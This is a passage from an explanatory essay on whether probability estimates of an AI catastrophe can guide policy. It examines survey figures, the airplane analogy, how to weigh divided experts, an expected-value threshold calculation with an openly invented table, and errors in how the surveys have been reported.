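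Opponents of restrictions could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others, so a government doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to leave people alone. That is a principle about who has to justify themselves, not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks that people who create a danger must first show it to be small will reach the opposite policy while knowing just as little about the probability.

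Another reply is that a range can guide policy where a single figure can't. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better defenses against AI-assisted hacking would qualify. The same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high. A government that checks only whether a policy does some good when the risk is negligible is in effect using the lowest estimate in the range.

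Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability, but object that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have too little evidence behind them. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) mostly misses this point when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability needs no past cases.

In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They also say that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead and that they favor numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They mainly want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced these figures. This version of the objection is easier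 to accept, because a person can agree with it and still use a range.

Forecasts of smaller disasters could eventually provide some of the missing track record. Harford describes a new project involving Philip Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose forecasts range from AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The project puts the chance of that largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of small losses, but a good record on those wouldn't prove skill at forecasting the largest.

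### A widespread belief that the risk isn't tiny

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks the exact percentage in her surveys is less informative than the widespread belief that the risk isn't tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor don't much object to estimates that only signal that some experts take the risk seriously, but they doubt that numbers are a good way to do this. They cite Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the risk at only 15%. They would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

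Grace's reading depends less on who replied than the 51% does. About three quarters of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of 1% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as the others, half of all the researchers invited would still give 1% or more. The same correction would cut the 51% to 26%.

However, her reading is more easily distorted by the answer format. If many researchers used 1% to mean "hardly any chance", the share who believe the risk is more than tiny could be much smaller than it looks. AI Impacts could check this by asking whether the risk is greater than one in 10,000, which wouldn't require anyone to choose a number.

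Her reading also assumes that fewer researchers would hold this belief if the risk were tiny. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is above 1%, and that this much concern among researchers is twice as likely if it is as if it isn't. The survey should raise that 20% to 33%. But if the same few arguments would have persuaded the researchers either way, the survey shouldn't change the reader's estimate. Grace's reading is therefore a good reason to examine the arguments for the danger, but it can't settle whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%.

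### The comparison with boarding an airplane

The best-known use of a threshold share is in a *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. They then reported that half of more than 700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

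The figure has a weaker basis than this suggests, because it fits only the loss-of-control wording, which 162 people answered. The essay's description is closer to the general wording, which had a median of 5%. In a television interview summarized in *Video Link*, Raskin instead paired the comparison with the outcome question, and "nearly half" was accurate for that question.

People don't need to expect a disaster to avoid it, and that part of the comparison holds up. A passenger would stay behind at a 10% chance of a crash, or even 1%, because missing a flight is minor compared with dying. They would do so even though the other half of the engineers thought the plane was safe.

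Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison wildly misleading, because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are made-up numbers. If half of a plane's engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing, they would probably have found a particular fault, such as a cracked wing, and could work out how likely that part was to fail. AI researchers have no crash records or tested models to work from. Most of them also didn't build the systems they were asked about, and many were thinking of machines that didn't exist yet.

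But this objection weakens the 10% figure more than it weakens the decision not to board. Regulators wouldn't let an airplane carry passengers without test flights or safety calculations, whatever its engineers guessed. Harari and colleagues make a similar point about medicines, which companies can't sell before testing their safety. That argument doesn't depend on a survey, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the regulator instead. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* replies that AI companies do run the equivalent of test flights. It says the alarming incidents happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, not in released products with reasonable safeguards.

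The choices also differ because a passenger who stays at the gate avoids the whole risk and gives up almost nothing, while a country that stops developing AI gives up possible cures and economic growth and remains exposed if others continue. Its citizens can't decide individually whether to take the risk. That is a reason to give them a say, but it doesn't show what they should choose.

### Choosing between divided experts

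Hanania, discussing an article by the economist Scott Sumner, asks what a non-expert should do when experts' answers differ so much. He says a non-expert can probably trust a consensus, but there is no consensus on this question.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence an outsider can use when experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. None of these clearly favors one side on AI catastrophe.

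An outsider can follow some of the arguments. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman says that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain how it would work. He compares AI that improves itself without human help to a living cell made from simple chemicals. Biologists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This is a good objection to forecasts that depend on runaway self-improvement, but a weaker one to forecasts in which people gradually give AI systems more power.

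Experts who agree may be relying on the same evidence, so counting them can overstate the support for their view. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* calls the number of experts who hold a belief a poor substitute for evidence, and the number of skeptics is no better a substitute.

Judging experts' credentials requires deciding which fields are relevant. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that national security specialists study dangerous risks constantly, but he had not seen many of them resign to warn about AI. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because people seldom resign over a danger that their own employer isn't causing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a stronger point, that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields where they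 expect the catastrophe to originate. An AI researcher may understand how a model could escape control without knowing how hard it is to make and spread a deadly virus.

The Los Angeles Times reports a suspicion that AI companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. But companies also earn money by releasing products quickly, which gives them a reason to play the dangers down. AI experts and superforecasters had similar track records on the tournament's resolved questions.

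An outsider who can't determine which group to trust can average the forecasts, weighted by their trust in each group. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned participants. An outsider would have to give the skeptics more than 95% of the weight to arrive at 1%, because even a little trust in the concerned group raises the average a lot. Very few outsiders could justify that much confidence in either side. Likewise, nobody should adopt 20% without being almost as sure that the skeptics are wrong.

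### When the probability changes the decision

The effect of *p*, the probability of a loss, depends on what someone is deciding. If a measure costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, it prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c/(r × L).

The second form gives a threshold that a decision-maker can calculate first. They then only have to judge whether *p* is above it, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly.

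If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, *L* is $8,000 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold for *p* | Worthwhile at 1%? | Worthwhile at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.125% | yes | yes |
| Long pause in AI development | $50 trillion | 20% | 3.1% | no | yes |
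| Reporting rule with little effect | $50 billion | 0.001% | 62.5% | no | no |

At 1%, the pause would prevent an expected loss of $16 trillion, which is less than the pause costs. At 10%, it would prevent an expected loss of $160 trillion. Raising *p* from 1% to 10% changes the decision only for measures whose threshold lies between those values. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies. That is true of the research and the reporting rule, but not of the pause.

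A critic of *The basic argument for AI safety* objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any single decade. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance that humanity will, within a decade, develop a technology it might not survive is enough to justify more research and precautions. The 1% is the chance that the technology is developed, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If humanity had a 20% chance of not surviving it, *p* would be 0.2%, which is still high enough to justify the research in the table but far too low to justify the pause.

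The table depends on *r* as much as on *p*. If the research removed only 0.001% of the risk, its threshold would be 12.5%, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if *p* were 10%. If a restriction increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, *r* would be negative, and a higher *p* would make the restriction worse. AI Impacts' extinction questions provide estimates of *p* but not of *r*, so even perfect survey results wouldn't be enough to choose a measure.

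Estimating *r* requires knowing how the harm would come about. Harford tells of a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would use mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfect forecast, it wouldn't have known what to build. Breakthrough Journal likewise urges people to examine the routes to a catastrophe. It cites a 2025 RAND study which found that nuclear war couldn't cause extinction, because there are too few usable warheads, though it could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions could therefore be very valuable without lowering the probability of extinction.

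A reader who is unsure of *p* should put the weighted average of the possible values into the formula, and that average depends mostly on the high ones. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally plausible has an average of about 5%, which is enough to justify the $50 trillion pause despite an even chance that the right figure is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against decisions like this one, where the case for an enormous cost depends on estimates that nobody can check. It is much weaker against the research, which is worthwhile at anything above 0.125%.

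*L* can cause a similar problem. Some people count everyone who might ever live, which makes *L* so large that almost any measure with the slightest chance of helping passes the test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh said that economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are uncertain. It therefore makes sense to check whether a measure still passes when *L* counts only people alive today.

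### Forecasts that already assume regulation

In the formula, *p* is the risk without the measure, but forecasters usually estimate what they think will happen, including what governments will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the forecast chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason.

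Suppose a forecaster gives effective AI regulation an 80% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% with it and 11% without it. The overall forecast is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11%, or 3%. A legislator who mistook the 3% for the risk without regulation would underestimate that risk by almost a factor of four. If the legislator then helped vote down the regulation because 3% seemed low, the forecast would no longer apply.

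A low forecast is an argument against regulating only if the forecaster assumed there would be no regulation. A high forecast can lead readers to overestimate the risk if they forget that the forecaster assumed nobody would act, as Marcus Williams did when forecasting 70%. AI Impacts didn't tell its respondents what to assume about regulation, so the 18.2% probably combines forecasts from people who assumed there would be regulation and people who didn't.

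It would be more useful to ask for both probabilities, as in the Delphi study, where experts rated each risk with and without practical countermeasures. The "without" case is still hard to define. The reader with the asteroid example pointed out that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. Forecasters would need to know how much of that ordinary work to assume in the "without" case.

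### Reporting the survey in a sentence

A correct one-sentence report of the 2024 survey could read: "In December 2024, 51% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A writer with more space could add that about one in ten of those invited replied, that the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.2%, and that two of the three versions of the question set no deadline.

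These sentences are incorrect:

| Incorrect sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "AI has a 51% chance of destroying humanity." | The 51% is a share of respondents, not a probability. |
| "Half of AI researchers expect AI to destroy humanity." | A person who gives an event a 10% chance doesn't expect it. |
| "Nearly half of AI researchers see no serious risk." | The other 49% answered below 10%, which includes answers such as 5%. |
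| "Researchers see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years." | No version asked about ten years or about extinction alone. |
| "A survey has found that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 18%." | The 18% is the respondents' average opinion, not a measurement of the risk. |

Published reports often combine several errors. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) said that half of the AI researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to" saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. It was AI Impacts, not Harris and Raskin, that surveyed the researchers, and the question also covered disempowerment. A correct version would be: "In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, at least half of the 162 researchers asked about loss of control gave a 10% or greater chance that it would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."
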